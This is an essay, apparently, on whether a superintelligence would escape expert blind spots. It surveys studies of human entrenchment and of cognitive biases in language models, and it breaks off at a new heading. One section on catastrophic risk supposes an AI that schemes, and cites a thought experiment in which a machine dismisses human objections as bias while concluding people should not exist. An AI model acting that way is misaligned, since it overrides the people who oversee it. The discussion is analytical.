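# Would a superintelligence escape the blind spots of human experts and reach conclusions they miss?

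## The argument and its premises

Some writers on artificial intelligence argue that a sufficiently capable machine would reach correct conclusions that human specialists miss, because it would lack the habits, careers and past investments that keep specialists working in familiar ways. The argument appears in discussions of science, where the hope is for a better theory, and of moral philosophy, where the hope is for a better account of what people ought to do.

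A physicist might spend thirty years on perturbation theory, a method that starts from a problem physicists can solve exactly and treats everything else as a small correction. It works very well when the corrections are small but fails for the force that binds quarks inside a proton, where they are large. She knows that other methods exist, but learning one properly would take years, and her students, grants and reputation all depend on the method she has. A computer system could read the literature on every rival method, including those physicists gave up on, and would have no career tied to any of them. If one of those methods describes quarks better, the system seems more likely than she is to discover this.

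### The terms

A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all intellectual domains. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good wrote of a machine that could far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) defines a superintelligence as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

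If the definition of superintelligence includes philosophy among its domains, then a superintelligence is good at philosophy by definition, and we learn nothing about machines from saying so. It is uncertain whether the very capable systems people build will meet that definition. Chalmers treats it as an open question how far different mental capacities rise together; a machine might keep getting better at programming without getting better at social problems. The philosophy paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* goes further and rejects the idea of a single scale running from narrow AI through human level to superintelligence. It predicts that AI will be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others.

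A framework is the set of concepts, methods (such as perturbation theory) and assumptions that a field uses to pose and answer its questions. Expert entrenchment is a specialist's resistance to ideas from outside a familiar framework, whatever the cause. This resistance can be reasonable. A physicist who won't spend five years on an unproven formalism, for example, may have judged its odds of success well.

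A prior is the probability that a reasoner gives a hypothesis before seeing a particular piece of evidence. Suppose the physicist gives a new formalism a 1% chance of being the better one, and the machine gives it 20%. Both then see a result that is ten times more likely if the new formalism is better than if it isn't. By the rules of probability, the physicist should move to about 9% and the machine to about 71%. They still disagree, though both have responded correctly to the evidence. The physicist's 1% may reflect entrenchment or experience, depending on how she arrived at it.

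Finally, a question is checkable if people can confirm its answer by proof, experiment or later events. For example, people can check whether a formalism predicts the mass of a particle, but nobody has found a way to check whether it is wrong to bring people into a world with much suffering.

### Four premises

With these terms in place the argument runs as follows.

1. Experts miss some truths because of entrenchment.
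2. A superintelligence would not be entrenched.
3. Without entrenchment, and with greater ability, a superintelligence would find those truths.
4. Other superintelligences would find the same ones.

Premise 1 is a claim about why experts miss truths, but they also miss things because nobody has run the experiment or because the calculation is too long. In those cases, a machine gains nothing just from having no loyalties. The word "truths" also needs some care. Mabrok (2026), in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, argues that science as a whole has settled into frameworks that small changes no longer improve, although very different ones would do better. Much of what he thinks science has missed is therefore not a fact that anyone denies. He points out that Newton's mechanics and Lagrange's later reformulation give identical predictions, but only Lagrange's version extends naturally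 to field theory and general relativity. A physicist who had stuck with Newton's version would have missed a great deal without believing anything false as a result.

The case for premise 2 is mostly an inference from what machines lack. Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* lists faulty heuristics, human-centric biases and socially motivated cognition among the handicaps that a digital mind might escape. The inference is weaker than it looks, because a career is only one of the things that can keep a thinker within a framework. Concepts are part of a framework, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default, given how much human text goes into its training. So a machine with no career could still start out inside the specialists' framework from having read their work.

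Premise 3 combines two advantages, and it matters which one would lead the machine to conclusions that experts miss. One is sheer ability. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints a passage in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists ten advantages he expects digital minds to have. He notes that minor differences in brain size and wiring separate the achievements of humans from those of other apes, and that machine intelligence will allow far greater differences in computing resources and architecture. If ability is enough, the conclusion might hold even if premise 2 is false, because a machine with all the physicist's habits could find what she misses by working through a million more possibilities than she can. If ability mostly helps a thinker go further in the direction it is already going, the conclusion depends on premise 2.

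Premise 4 follows from premise 3 if premise 3 holds for every superintelligence, because superintelligences that all find the truths in question will agree about them. But people tend to reason in the other direction. They imagine seeing several machines agree and inferring that the machines are right, and premise 3 doesn't justify that inference.

### Who holds it, and what they need from it

Mabrok's version of the argument is about science, and about AI in general rather than superintelligence. He says that years of training in one formalism make switching so hard that a physics graduate stays with it even if a superior one exists, whereas an AI has "no career to protect" and no doctorate in any one formalism. He cites no evidence for this contrast, but he does answer the objection that AI systems learn from the same literature that is stuck in the established formalism.

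His version doesn't include premise 4, and he comes close to denying it. He imagines an alien civilisation that started from different problems and mathematics, and whose science makes the same predictions as ours in a form we wouldn't recognise. If that is possible, then two superintelligences could presumably also agree on every measurement while working in different frameworks.

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the philosopher-blogger Bentham's Bulldog applies the argument to philosophy and gives odds of perhaps 60% that people could, at least in principle, make AIs able to work out the correct answers to major questions in ethics. The essay argues that human intuitions often go wrong because of bias (people neglect the scale of a problem they can't picture, for instance), and that a superintelligence presumably wouldn't have the standard biases. But it also says it is "not obvious" that general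 superintelligence brings exceptional ability in philosophy.

How much of the argument a person needs depends on what they want to use it for. A scientist who only wants machines to suggest neglected theories needs just premise 1 and a weaker version of premise 2, on which the machine's leanings differ from those of her colleagues. Experiments can then test the theories, so the machine could be useful even if it were wrong nine times in ten.

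It takes much more to justify believing the machine over the experts before anyone has checked its conclusions. That requires premises 1 to 3 at full strength, unless the machine has a record of being right on similar questions. Such a record can replace the argument, and nobody has to settle why the experts went wrong. Philosophy offers no such record, or at least no direct one, so premise 4 starts to matter, because agreement among separately built machines is one of the few remaining signs that they are right. Bentham's Bulldog proposes training several different AIs and trusting them where they agree.

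The most ambitious conclusion is that a superintelligence would behave well because it would work out how one ought to behave. The four premises together don't establish this, because it also requires that moral questions have answers that hold whatever values a reasoner starts from, and that the superintelligence act on those answers once it has them.

### Five claims that people run together

Much of the confusion comes from conflating five claims, none of which implies the next: that a machine would be free of human biases, that it would be free of all biases, that it would be right, that it would agree with other capable systems, and that it would act on its conclusions.

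A machine without any known human bias wouldn't neglect large numbers, defend a reputation, or favor an idea because it was the first one to work. It might still have faults of its own. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* predicts that AI systems will combine superhuman insight with surprising errors that few humans would make, sometimes within a single domain. Such errors might be harder to catch than familiar ones, because human reviewers have learned to look for human mistakes.

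No learner can be free of all biases, if "bias" means any preference that the data don't determine. Given the numbers 2, 4, 8, most people keep doubling and continue with 16. But the rule "square the position, subtract the position, add two" also yields 2, 4, 8, and it continues with 14. Both rules fit the three numbers, so a learner has to prefer one kind of rule over another to make any prediction. Computer scientists call that preference an inductive bias, and a superintelligence will have one too. It is more useful to ask whether its preferences suit the world, and more evidence can help answer that more easily for particles than for ethics.

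Good reasoning does not guarantee a true conclusion. Bentham's Bulldog raises the possibility that careful reflection only makes beliefs more consistent, so a thinker with the wrong starting points ends up consistent but wrong. Conversely, an entrenched expert is often right, and may be right for poor reasons, so showing that a belief has a biased origin does not show that it is false.

Agreement among machines is evidence that they are right only to the extent that they would probably have disagreed if they were wrong. Two systems that learned from nearly the same text by nearly the same methods would probably make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence. It is stronger evidence if they reached their conclusion by different routes. Bentham's Bulldog argues that machines that track the truth should converge, meaning that they should arrive at the same conclusions. This is reasonable,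 but it doesn't follow that a conclusion is true because machines converge on it.

A machine could correctly work out what morality requires and still have no inclination to do it, as often happens with people. Chalmers frames this as an old dispute between David Hume and Immanuel Kant. Hume held that a system could have any values, however rational it was, while Kant held that a fully rational being would also be moral. If Kant was right, and if intelligence goes along with his kind of rationality, an explosion of intelligence would bring an explosion of morality. Chalmers leans towards Hume but isn't certain. Evidence that a machine reasons well about ethics isn't evidence that it will behave ethically, unless one already accepts Kant's view.

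### Why it bears on catastrophic risk

The argument affects whether people would give such a system power. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues for handing over most high-stakes decisions to AIs, in large part because their judgement would be better. Under this proposal, people would first need, among other things, to have strong evidence that the AIs aren't scheming, test them on lower-stakes decisions such as running a company, and confirm their aptitude for philosophy. It is sensible to require trustworthy motives and philosophical aptitude separately, since a machine could have one without the other.

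A mistake at that point could be very large. The essay compares two theories of how to value populations. Totalism counts only the sum of welfare, while critical-level theories count an extra life as good only if its welfare passes some threshold. A critical-level theorist's ideal world might contain about 1% of the possible value by totalist standards, and a totalist's ideal world might be actively bad by critical-level standards. A machine that confidently picked the wrong theory and controlled the relevant resources could therefore do enormous damage even if it reasoned flawlessly from its premises.

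The other worry is whether anyone would notice if a superintelligence were wrong. Premise 1 lets people explain away any objection from experts by saying that the experts are entrenched, so someone who accepts it too readily will discount objections that ought to make them stop. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2017) gives an extreme example in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, a thought experiment in which a benevolent machine concludes that people should not exist and attributes their inability to see this to bias. People would protest in the same way whether or not the machine was right.

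Distrusting every strange conclusion isn't safe either. Bentham's Bulldog thinks people might not believe an AI whose moral answers differ from their own, and wants AIs to hold some moral views that people don't, as a sign of real aptitude. Forethought, the research organisation that published both essays, also interviewed the blogger, and its notes to the interview mention the danger that selecting against "weird" moral outputs could lock in something mediocre. Training a model to drop every moral conclusion that reviewers find bizarre will remove some dangerous errors, but if premise 1 is true of ethics, it will also remove some of the insights people consulted the model to get.

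## How training and past investment limit human experts

Premise 1 holds that experts miss some truths because of entrenchment, which can have several causes. A chess master may overlook a move because a familiar one came to mind first. A company may keep funding a failing project because it has already spent money on it, and a scientific field may keep pursuing one approach because nobody wants to challenge its leading figure. A philosopher's verdict on a moral case may depend on which case she read just before it. Researchers have studied all of these, but several of the studies show only that experts were slow or inconsistent. To support the premise, a study has to show that experts got something wrong.

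### Habit

The Einstellung effect is the tendency of a familiar solution to stop a person from finding a better one. The psychologist Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with puzzles about water jars. In an example from *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014), the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the task is to measure out 100. The solution is to fill the largest jar, pour off 21, and then pour off 3 twice.

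Luchins's volunteers solved five water-jar puzzles in a row with one method. That method also worked on the next two puzzles, but a shorter one did too. For example, to measure 20 units with jars of 23, 49 and 3, they could simply fill the 23-unit jar and pour off 3. Over 80% of the volunteers kept using the long method. Luchins then set a puzzle that only the short method could solve, and 64% failed it, compared with 5% of people who had not done the first five puzzles.

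In *Inflexibility of Experts*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet tested chess players who were all at least three standard deviations better than the average rated player. They showed each player a position that could be won in five moves with a "smothered mate", a sequence that every young player learns, or in three moves with a less familiar sequence. The players had unlimited time to find the shortest win. All the grandmasters found it, but only half of the international masters, 18% of the masters and none of the candidate masters did.

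The players who failed did know the three-move win. When the researchers moved one bishop so that the smothered mate no longer worked, every one of them found it. The researchers also gave the altered position to weaker players. Masters given the original position found the three-move win about as often as players three standard deviations below them given the altered one (18% against 13%). An average player normally has no chance against an expert three standard deviations stronger.

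The players who missed the shorter win weren't lazy, since they spent about as long looking for it as those who found it, roughly eight or nine seconds. In *Why good thoughts block better ones* (2008), Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet tracked players' eyes during such searches. The players reported that they were looking for a better solution, but they kept looking at the parts of the board that mattered to the one they already had. *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010), a later review, describes this bias as unconscious. Experts also underestimate it in others. A dozen strong players who had seen both solutions predicted that 74% of masters and 59% of candidate masters would find the shorter one.

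The chess players wrongly named the smothered mate as the shortest win, though it did win. Their only error was thinking that nothing better existed, much like the physicist who sticks with Newton's version of mechanics and gets all her predictions right. The effect also seems to occur only when the familiar idea works. In *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* (Sheridan and Reingold, 2013), every expert avoided the familiar move in the positions where it was a blunder.

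The strongest players were the least affected. This result damages premise 1 the most, because if training caused fixation in any simple way, the grandmasters should have been the worst. Bilalić and colleagues found the same pattern when they set four more ordinary positions and asked for the best move. International masters and grandmasters found it 92% of the time, masters 69% and candidate masters 35%. On an easier fifth position, all the experts succeeded and only weaker players fell for the familiar move. In another experiment, 12 specialists in one line of play had to revive a plan that they had just correctly rejected in a similar position. Four of the five grandmasters managed it, and none of the other seven players did.

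This may not carry over to a new scientific framework. Bilalić and colleagues suggest that the familiar pattern comes to mind first because players remember it from so many games. Grandmasters have also seen the rarer pattern often enough to think of it in the few seconds they spend looking further. But a scientist can't have any such experience with a framework that nobody has worked out yet.

An older experiment by Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg, which Bilalić and colleagues discuss, comes closer to that situation. Bridge players played against a computer under altered rules, and deep changes to the game disrupted experts more than novices, though the experts still played better. Bilalić and colleagues discount the result because they consider bridge with new rules a new game, in which nobody is an expert. That objection is fair if the question is whether experts are inflexible within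 their own field, but premise 1 is partly about fields whose rules need changing, so the altered game may be the better comparison.

### Past investment

The sunk-cost effect is the tendency to continue something because of what one has already spent on it and cannot recover. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, tested it with season tickets at Ohio University's theatre. The first 60 people who asked for one were randomly assigned to pay the full price of $15 or a discounted price of $13 or $8. What they had paid should not have affected whether they then went to a particular play. Arkes and Blumer excluded six people who had bought as couples. Among the rest, those who paid full price used an average of 4.11 tickets over the first five plays, while the two discount groups used 3.32 and 3.29. Over the last five plays, the groups didn't differ significantly.

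The experiment is weaker evidence than it first appears. Its differences passed the usual 5% threshold for significance only because Arkes and Blumer used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. Ordinary two-tailed tests would have given about 7% or 8%. A $2 discount also reduced attendance as much as a $7 discount did, which is odd if people attended because of how much they had spent.

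Their questionnaires produced much larger effects. They asked 48 students to imagine running an airline company that had spent $9 million of its $10 million budget on developing a plane that radar couldn't detect. A rival had then begun selling a better one. Forty-one students said they would spend the last $1 million to finish their plane. They asked another 60 students whether they would spend their last $1 million to start such a project, and 10 said yes.

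In a further experiment, students judging the nearly finished plane gave it a 41% chance of financial success on average, while students judging the proposed plane gave it 34%. This finding is the closest to premise 1 because it concerns people's beliefs as well as their choices. But the gap is small, and a nearly finished plane might really be slightly more likely to succeed than a proposed one.

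Training in economics didn't help students ignore sunk costs. When asked to imagine they had paid for both a $100 ski trip and a $50 trip they expected to enjoy more, about a third said they would go on the $100 trip. The share was about the same among students whose economics course had covered sunk costs that term. But some students may have chosen the $100 trip because they were drawn to its higher price. In an earlier version, 33 of 61 students chose the more expensive trip, and when Arkes and Blumer described both trips as radio prizes, so that nobody had spent anything, 44 of 86 still chose it.

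Later researchers have found sunk-cost effects in many settings, although the details are less certain. Zhu and Feldman, in *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste*, repeated three studies that Arkes published in 1996 on the wish to avoid waste, which he and Blumer had also used to explain their results. With 659 participants, they replicated two of the three. Petrov, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*, repeated a 2001 study that had found weaker effects for time than for money. Chambers (2023) titled his assessment of their work *Mixed evidence for the hypothesis that sunk cost effects are weaker for time than money*. The difference between time and money matters here because most of what a scientist has put into her framework is time. Neither team repeated the theatre experiment.

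Arkes and Blumer's participants were theatregoers and students, not specialists deciding whether to abandon a framework. Their choices apply only by analogy to a physicist with thirty years in perturbation theory. The analogy is hard to test because she also faces a switching cost, the future effort of moving to another framework, which is a legitimate reason to stay. An observer can't easily tell whether she stays for that reason or because of what she has already invested. The sunk-cost studies show that people can be inconsistent about when to stop, but they give only indirect support to the claim that investment leads experts into error.

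### Social position

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it, not because it persuades those opponents. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied what happened to fields in the life sciences after a leading scientist died. They identified 452 eminent scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61. They used software that matches articles by topic to find the small subfields around each scientist's recent papers, then compared these 3,076 subfields with about 31,000 similar ones whose eminent scientists were still alive.

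After a star's death, publications by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields. Publications by everyone else rose by 8.6%, and after five years the increase had made up for the lost work. The increase among non-collaborators followed both sudden deaths and long illnesses, so it probably wasn't caused by stars arranging their succession.

The newcomers' papers were unusually highly cited. The number of papers in the top 1% by citations rose by about 38%, and the number in the next 4% rose by about 26%, but the number in the bottom quarter didn't rise. Most of the researchers behind the growth had done little or no work in the subfield before, though they weren't necessarily young. They worked on its central topics but brought in ideas from elsewhere, and the growth came from papers that cited no earlier work in the subfield.

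Few of the 452 stars were in a position to block outsiders' grants or papers. Only three had sat on the panels that review grants for the US National Institutes of Health in the five years before they died, and only three had been journal editors. The growth was concentrated in subfields that had lost an especially eminent star, so Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had instead been reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. Surviving collaborators may also have mattered, since there was no sign of growth from outsiders where relatively many of those collaborators had sat on grant panels. These comparisons are only correlations, and the subfields could differ in other ways.

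The study shows that these fields were slow to take up useful ideas. Azoulay and colleagues say in the working-paper version that stars tend to keep their position "a bit too long". The study doesn't show that the stars were wrong, because nobody measured what they believed, and the newcomers' work mostly didn't overturn earlier findings. Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality, since some of the newcomers' citations might otherwise have gone to the star. Still, if highly cited work appeared only after a death, the field had probably been missing something it could have had earlier, which could happen even if every scientist in it behaved sensibly.

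Azoulay and colleagues note that researchers who tested Planck's own claim, that established scientists are slower than novices to accept revolutionary ideas, have found little support for it. They suggest that scientists would lose too much by ignoring a real revolution once it arrives, and that rivalry and status have more influence on ordinary research, where no single result settles the matter.

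Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents move, but most geologists rejected the idea for decades, partly because he couldn't convincingly explain what could move them. In the 1960s, surveys of the sea floor's magnetism supplied much stronger evidence, and most of the field accepted the idea within a few years. Deaths and retirements can't explain a change that fast, so many geologists must have changed their minds. It is hard to say how much of the field's earlier resistance was entrenchment and how much was a reasonable response to weak evidence.

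### Framing and order

Philosophers are trained to notice when irrelevant details influence an argument. Yet when Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave moral puzzles to philosophers and other people in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, the order of the puzzles swayed all the groups about equally. In a larger study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, they looked for conditions under which expertise would help. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

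Some of the puzzles were about a runaway boxcar that will kill five people. In one, a person can divert it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one. In another, the person can stop it by pushing a hiker into its path. Of the participants who read the sidetrack case first, 24% rated the two acts as morally equivalent, compared with 45% of those who read the pushing case first. The shift was not significantly smaller among philosophers than among other academics. Professors who specialised in ethics were, if anything, more affected. The share who rated their two cases equivalently was 26% in one order and 56% in the other, although there were only 99 of them.

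Participants also chose how to respond to a disaster expected to kill 800 people. Some chose between saving 200 for certain and taking a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Others read the same options in terms of how many would die. Among philosophers, 79% took the gamble when the options were worded in terms of deaths and 32% when they were worded in terms of people saved. The figures for non-philosophers were 83% and 43%.

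Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half the participants to consider other ways of describing each case and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took nearly twice as long as the rest, but wording and order affected them just as much. Philosophers who claimed expertise on these puzzles, or who said they already had stable opinions about them, were no less affected. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also mention earlier work in which intelligence analysts were more prone than college students to the framing effect in a similar disaster problem.

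The psychologist David Mandel disputes that the wording is irrelevant. He argues that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", in which case preferring the certain option makes sense. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that experts would presumably know the numbers are meant to be exact, and that if experts did read them as minimums, the wording should have had the same effect in both disaster cases, which it didn't. They leave open the possibility of another rational explanation.

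Even if the wording is irrelevant, the results show that the answers were inconsistent, but we can't tell from them which answers were wrong. Both disaster plans save 200 people on average, so a philosopher could reasonably find them equally good and choose between them based on the wording. For the boxcar cases, we would need to know the right answer to say which order led people away from it.

Order effects on questionnaire answers may also not extend to philosophers' published views. Schwitzgebel and Cushman say they wouldn't expect the philosophers best known for writing about these cases to reverse their views because of the order. Their evidence on general principles is mixed. In the 2012 study, the order of the cases affected how many philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a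 side effect. 62% endorsed it after one order and 46% after the other. In the larger study, the shares were 59% and 62%, a small difference in the opposite direction. Philosophers' views on principles may be more stable than their judgments about cases, although the particular cases they had read did affect their answers about another principle.

Feedback is one plausible reason why skill would protect chess players but not philosophers. A chess player who overlooks a better move may lose the game and can look up the better move afterwards, whereas nobody can show a philosopher that she misjudged the boxcar case. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that training with feedback might reduce bias better than logic and reflection do. If that is right, entrenchment should be worst on questions that people can't check, where it is also hardest to show that the experts are wrong.

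### Careers and learning from experience

Of the four causes, only social position clearly depends on having a human career. An outsider who challenges a leading scientist risks wasting years and damaging their reputation. A machine would not face these risks, but people would still decide which of its ideas to fund and publish, so part of the barrier would remain. The newcomers in the star-death study also brought ideas from other fields, which a machine would not gain just by having no career to protect.

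Past investment is a less clear case. Only someone with a long career can have thirty years invested in a framework, but people with nothing at stake can still treat money already spent as a reason to continue. When Arkes and Blumer told students that the radar project belonged to another company, 37 of 58 still wanted to finish it, while only 2 of 37 would have started it. The students may have been applying a general rule against waste, which a machine could learn from people without having spent anything itself.

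People can fall into habits and be swayed by framing without having a career at stake. Luchins's volunteers formed a habit after five puzzles, and no one's job depended on the boxcar question. Fixation seems to come from learning which solutions usually work, so any system that learns from experience could develop it, which is why researchers also look for it in language models. Framing effects appear in people with and without specialist training, and a machine that learned from human descriptions of choices might pick them up too. The chess results suggest that if a machine does escape fixation, it will be because it has learned more than the experts, not because it has no career.

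## Blind spots that AI systems inherit, and new ones

Nobody can experiment on a superintelligence yet, but researchers have given language models many of the tests psychologists give people. The results bear on premise 2, the claim that a superintelligence would not be entrenched. Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word in an enormous amount of human writing, so they are good systems to test for habits inherited from people.

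### The bootstrap paradox

Mabrok argues that AI could have trouble getting science out of the frameworks it has settled into, because AI systems learn from a scientific record written by people working inside those frameworks. If nobody has written about a better framework, it won't be in the training data, and the system's output will cluster around what scientists already think. To reach the better framework, the system would have to go well beyond its training data, and that is where current systems are least reliable. He calls this the bootstrap paradox and gives five replies to it.

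He first replies that the record also contains ideas that scientists dropped. Haithem Taha, an engineer at the University of California, Irvine, built a new theory of aerodynamic lift from Heinrich Hertz's nineteenth-century principle of mechanics. The standard theory works only for wings with a single sharp trailing edge. The pioneers of aviation could have used Hertz's principle. An AI could try pairing every forgotten formalism with every open problem, which no person has time to do.

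The second reply is that the record also includes the failures of current frameworks, such as unsolved problems and anomalous results, and an AI could look for what these have in common. The third is that AI inherits the content of human knowledge but not the mechanisms that keep people from leaving a framework. The fourth is that AI can work with mathematical structures without the mental pictures that make some steps feel natural and others unthinkable. The fifth is that people could ask an AI to simulate other histories of science, such as one in which physics developed from Leibniz's idea that space is only a set of relations between things.

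The first two replies seem the strongest, because they depend mostly on wide reading and patience. A system with every human bias could still list the pairings, but it would also have to recognise a good one, and its judgement comes from the same record. The fifth reply is weaker. A system that learned its physics from Newton's successors would have to keep setting that physics aside, and it would be hard to tell whether it had succeeded.

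The third reply matters most here because it is nearly the same as premise 2. Mabrok's example is an approach that physicists ignore because it went out of fashion in the 1970s. He expects an AI to take it seriously, since an AI has no fashions to follow. But a language model also learns from text how to weigh ideas. If physicists stopped working on an approach, fewer pages discuss it, and some describe it as a dead end. A model that learns to predict those pages may learn the dismissal along with the approach.

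Mabrok's list of mechanisms makes the distinction harder to maintain. Some are institutional, such as grants and prestige, which don't affect a machine. Others are habits a machine could learn from textbooks, such as using a particular notation or treating every nonlinear problem as a small departure from a linear one. So the third reply is right about careers, but we need experiments to tell whether it is right about habits of thought.

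He also warns that AI could make the problem worse even if it had no biases. Most AI work in science speeds up research within existing frameworks, which makes those frameworks more productive and therefore harder to abandon.

### Fixation on familiar problems

Luchins's volunteers and the chess masters missed a better solution because a familiar one came to mind first. Researchers usually test language models for the same tendency by taking a problem the model has probably seen many times and changing a detail so that the familiar answer is wrong. This error should be easier to avoid than the human one, since the chess experts seemed to fixate on a familiar move only when it worked.

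*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models and people on 30 well-known riddles and altered versions of them. One riddle asks how a cowboy can ride into town on Friday, stay three days and ride out on Friday. The answer is that his horse is called Friday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is no trick. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered every question ten times. They got 84.9% of the original riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones. One hundred people, who answered six questions each, got 50.5% of the original riddles right and 80.5% of the altered ones.

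In about nine in ten of their errors on the altered riddles, the models looked for a trick that wasn't there. Memorisation seems to be part of the cause. To measure it, the researchers showed each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version.

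This looks like the Einstellung effect, but the models can't simply have copied it from people, who made the opposite mistake. They probably formed the habit themselves, by reading far more riddles than any person has. A question that looks like a riddle usually is one, so the habit isn't obviously unreasonable. Fascendini and colleagues accept that it may be a sensible bet, but point out that the models still failed to check what the question required. The habit was weakest in Gemini 3.1 Pro, which read the large majority of altered riddles literally, while each of the other models looked for a trick in more than a third of its answers.

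Those models all answered without extended reasoning, the long written working that newer systems can produce before they answer. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, found that models can still go wrong with such working, even when it identifies the changed detail. They altered 84 competition mathematics problems and wrote 80 simplified versions of famous puzzles. One puzzle was based on Fibonacci's problem about breeding rabbits, but the rabbits were permanently infertile, so their number never changes. A reasoning model reinterpreted "permanently" as "temporarily" and went back to the Fibonacci sequence.

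Jang and colleagues tested models on 34 altered problems from the AIME, an American math competition. Among attempts in which the model understood the new condition, the reasoning model QwQ-32B was correct 49% of the time, compared with 59% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a similar model that doesn't reason at length before answering. The margins of error overlap, and the gap is smaller when all attempts are counted (42% and 46%, respectively). The study is therefore only weak evidence that reasoning made fixation worse, and it doesn't show that reasoning eliminated it.

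Kim, Podlasek and colleagues wrote 100 medical questions with misleading familiar cues and gave them to physicians and language models (*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, 2025). In one question, a patient takes blood thinners, which usually suggests a bleed in the brain, but the question also states that the patient has no brain. Five physicians averaged 66%. The best models in the test, from 2024 and early 2025, scored lower, with DeepSeek-R1 at 52% and OpenAI's o1 at 48%.

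The physicians and the models did not find the same questions hard. On the 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong, DeepSeek-R1 scored 51%, almost the same as its overall average. The sample is small, but it suggests that the model's weaknesses had little to do with the physicians'. That is roughly what a scientist would want if the machine's only role were to suggest neglected ideas. It is less reassuring for someone who wants to defer to the machine, because the model was also overconfident in its wrong answers.

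Newer models made a similar mistake. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 5,383 pairs of cases. The two cases in each pair differ only in the decisive evidence, which changes the diagnosis. Among pairs where the model got the first case right, GPT-5 wrongly repeated that diagnosis for the second 52% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 61% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 43%. Within the Qwen3 family, size helped only up to a point. The rate fell from 54% at 14 billion parameters to 43% at 32 billion, but was still 43% at 235 billion.

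No physicians took this test, and they might have found it hard too, because Chen and colleagues chose cases in which the two diseases were almost equally likely. A panel of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 vetted each altered case, and at least two of the three had to agree that the evidence pointed to the new disease. This suggests that the models had the knowledge they needed. At least some of them could recognise the right diagnosis when someone named it, but they often failed to reach it unprompted, just as the chess masters missed a solution they knew.

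Better instructions help somewhat. Chen and colleagues built a system around Qwen3-32B that searches for evidence separating the rival diagnoses and draws on stored experience from training cases. This cut the rate of repeated diagnoses from 43% to 34%. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) found that showing models worked examples before altered school problems raised their scores, but a gap of more than 30% remained between the altered problems and the originals.

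### Anchoring

Anchoring occurs when an arbitrary number pulls a person's estimate towards it. It is probably the human bias that researchers have found most consistently in language models, though its strength varies a lot. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, measured it in six open models and found mostly positive effects of very different sizes.

In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) compared anchoring with five other biases by giving seven models 30 business decisions. Each decision had two versions that differed only in something that shouldn't matter, such as an irrelevant number or a change of wording. Anchoring was the only bias that affected the models in the same direction as people. Changes of wording reliably had the opposite effect on the models from the one they have on people. Loss aversion, confirmation bias and persistence with failing projects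 also tended to run opposite to the human pattern, though less reliably.

A reversed bias is still a bias, because the irrelevant detail still changes the answer. Anyone who tested these models only for human errors might have concluded that framing no longer affected them, when it affected them in an unfamiliar way.

Kraishan also compared each reasoning model with a version that didn't reason. In all four model families the reasoning version was slightly more biased, but the average difference was 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 and could easily be due to chance. Biases didn't shrink as the models reasoned for longer, either, but none of them reasoned for very long. GPT-5.1 used fewer than 120 tokens (words or parts of words) on average, whatever limit Kraishan set. The results are therefore weak evidence about a system that works on a problem for hours. Telling the models to restate every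 number in the question before answering reduced anchoring on all five questions that tested it, although five is too few to be sure.

Other researchers disagree about whether newer models anchor less. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) summarises the conflicting findings. Huang and colleagues tested 11 models and found less anchoring in the larger models and the reasoning models. Takenami and colleagues found that reasoning models anchored less when negotiating prices. But Lou and Sun found that stronger GPT models still anchored, even when told to ignore the anchor.

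Part of the disagreement may come from how much the models knew about the quantities. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) asked gpt-oss-120B, an openly available OpenAI model, about real and invented quantities. The anchor typically had no effect on the model's answers about real quantities, but the model more or less repeated the anchor when the quantity was invented. People usually move about halfway towards the anchor. Bose points out that repeating it may be rational when the question contains no other information.

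*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes Owusu and Feldman's finding that models resisted anchors when they were confident, even if they were wrong, and gave way when they were unsure, even if they had been right. If something similar holds for ideas as well as numbers, it would weaken premise 2. On open scientific questions, a model has no settled answer to fall back on, so it might rely heavily on what its questioner, often an expert, suggests.

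### Failing projects

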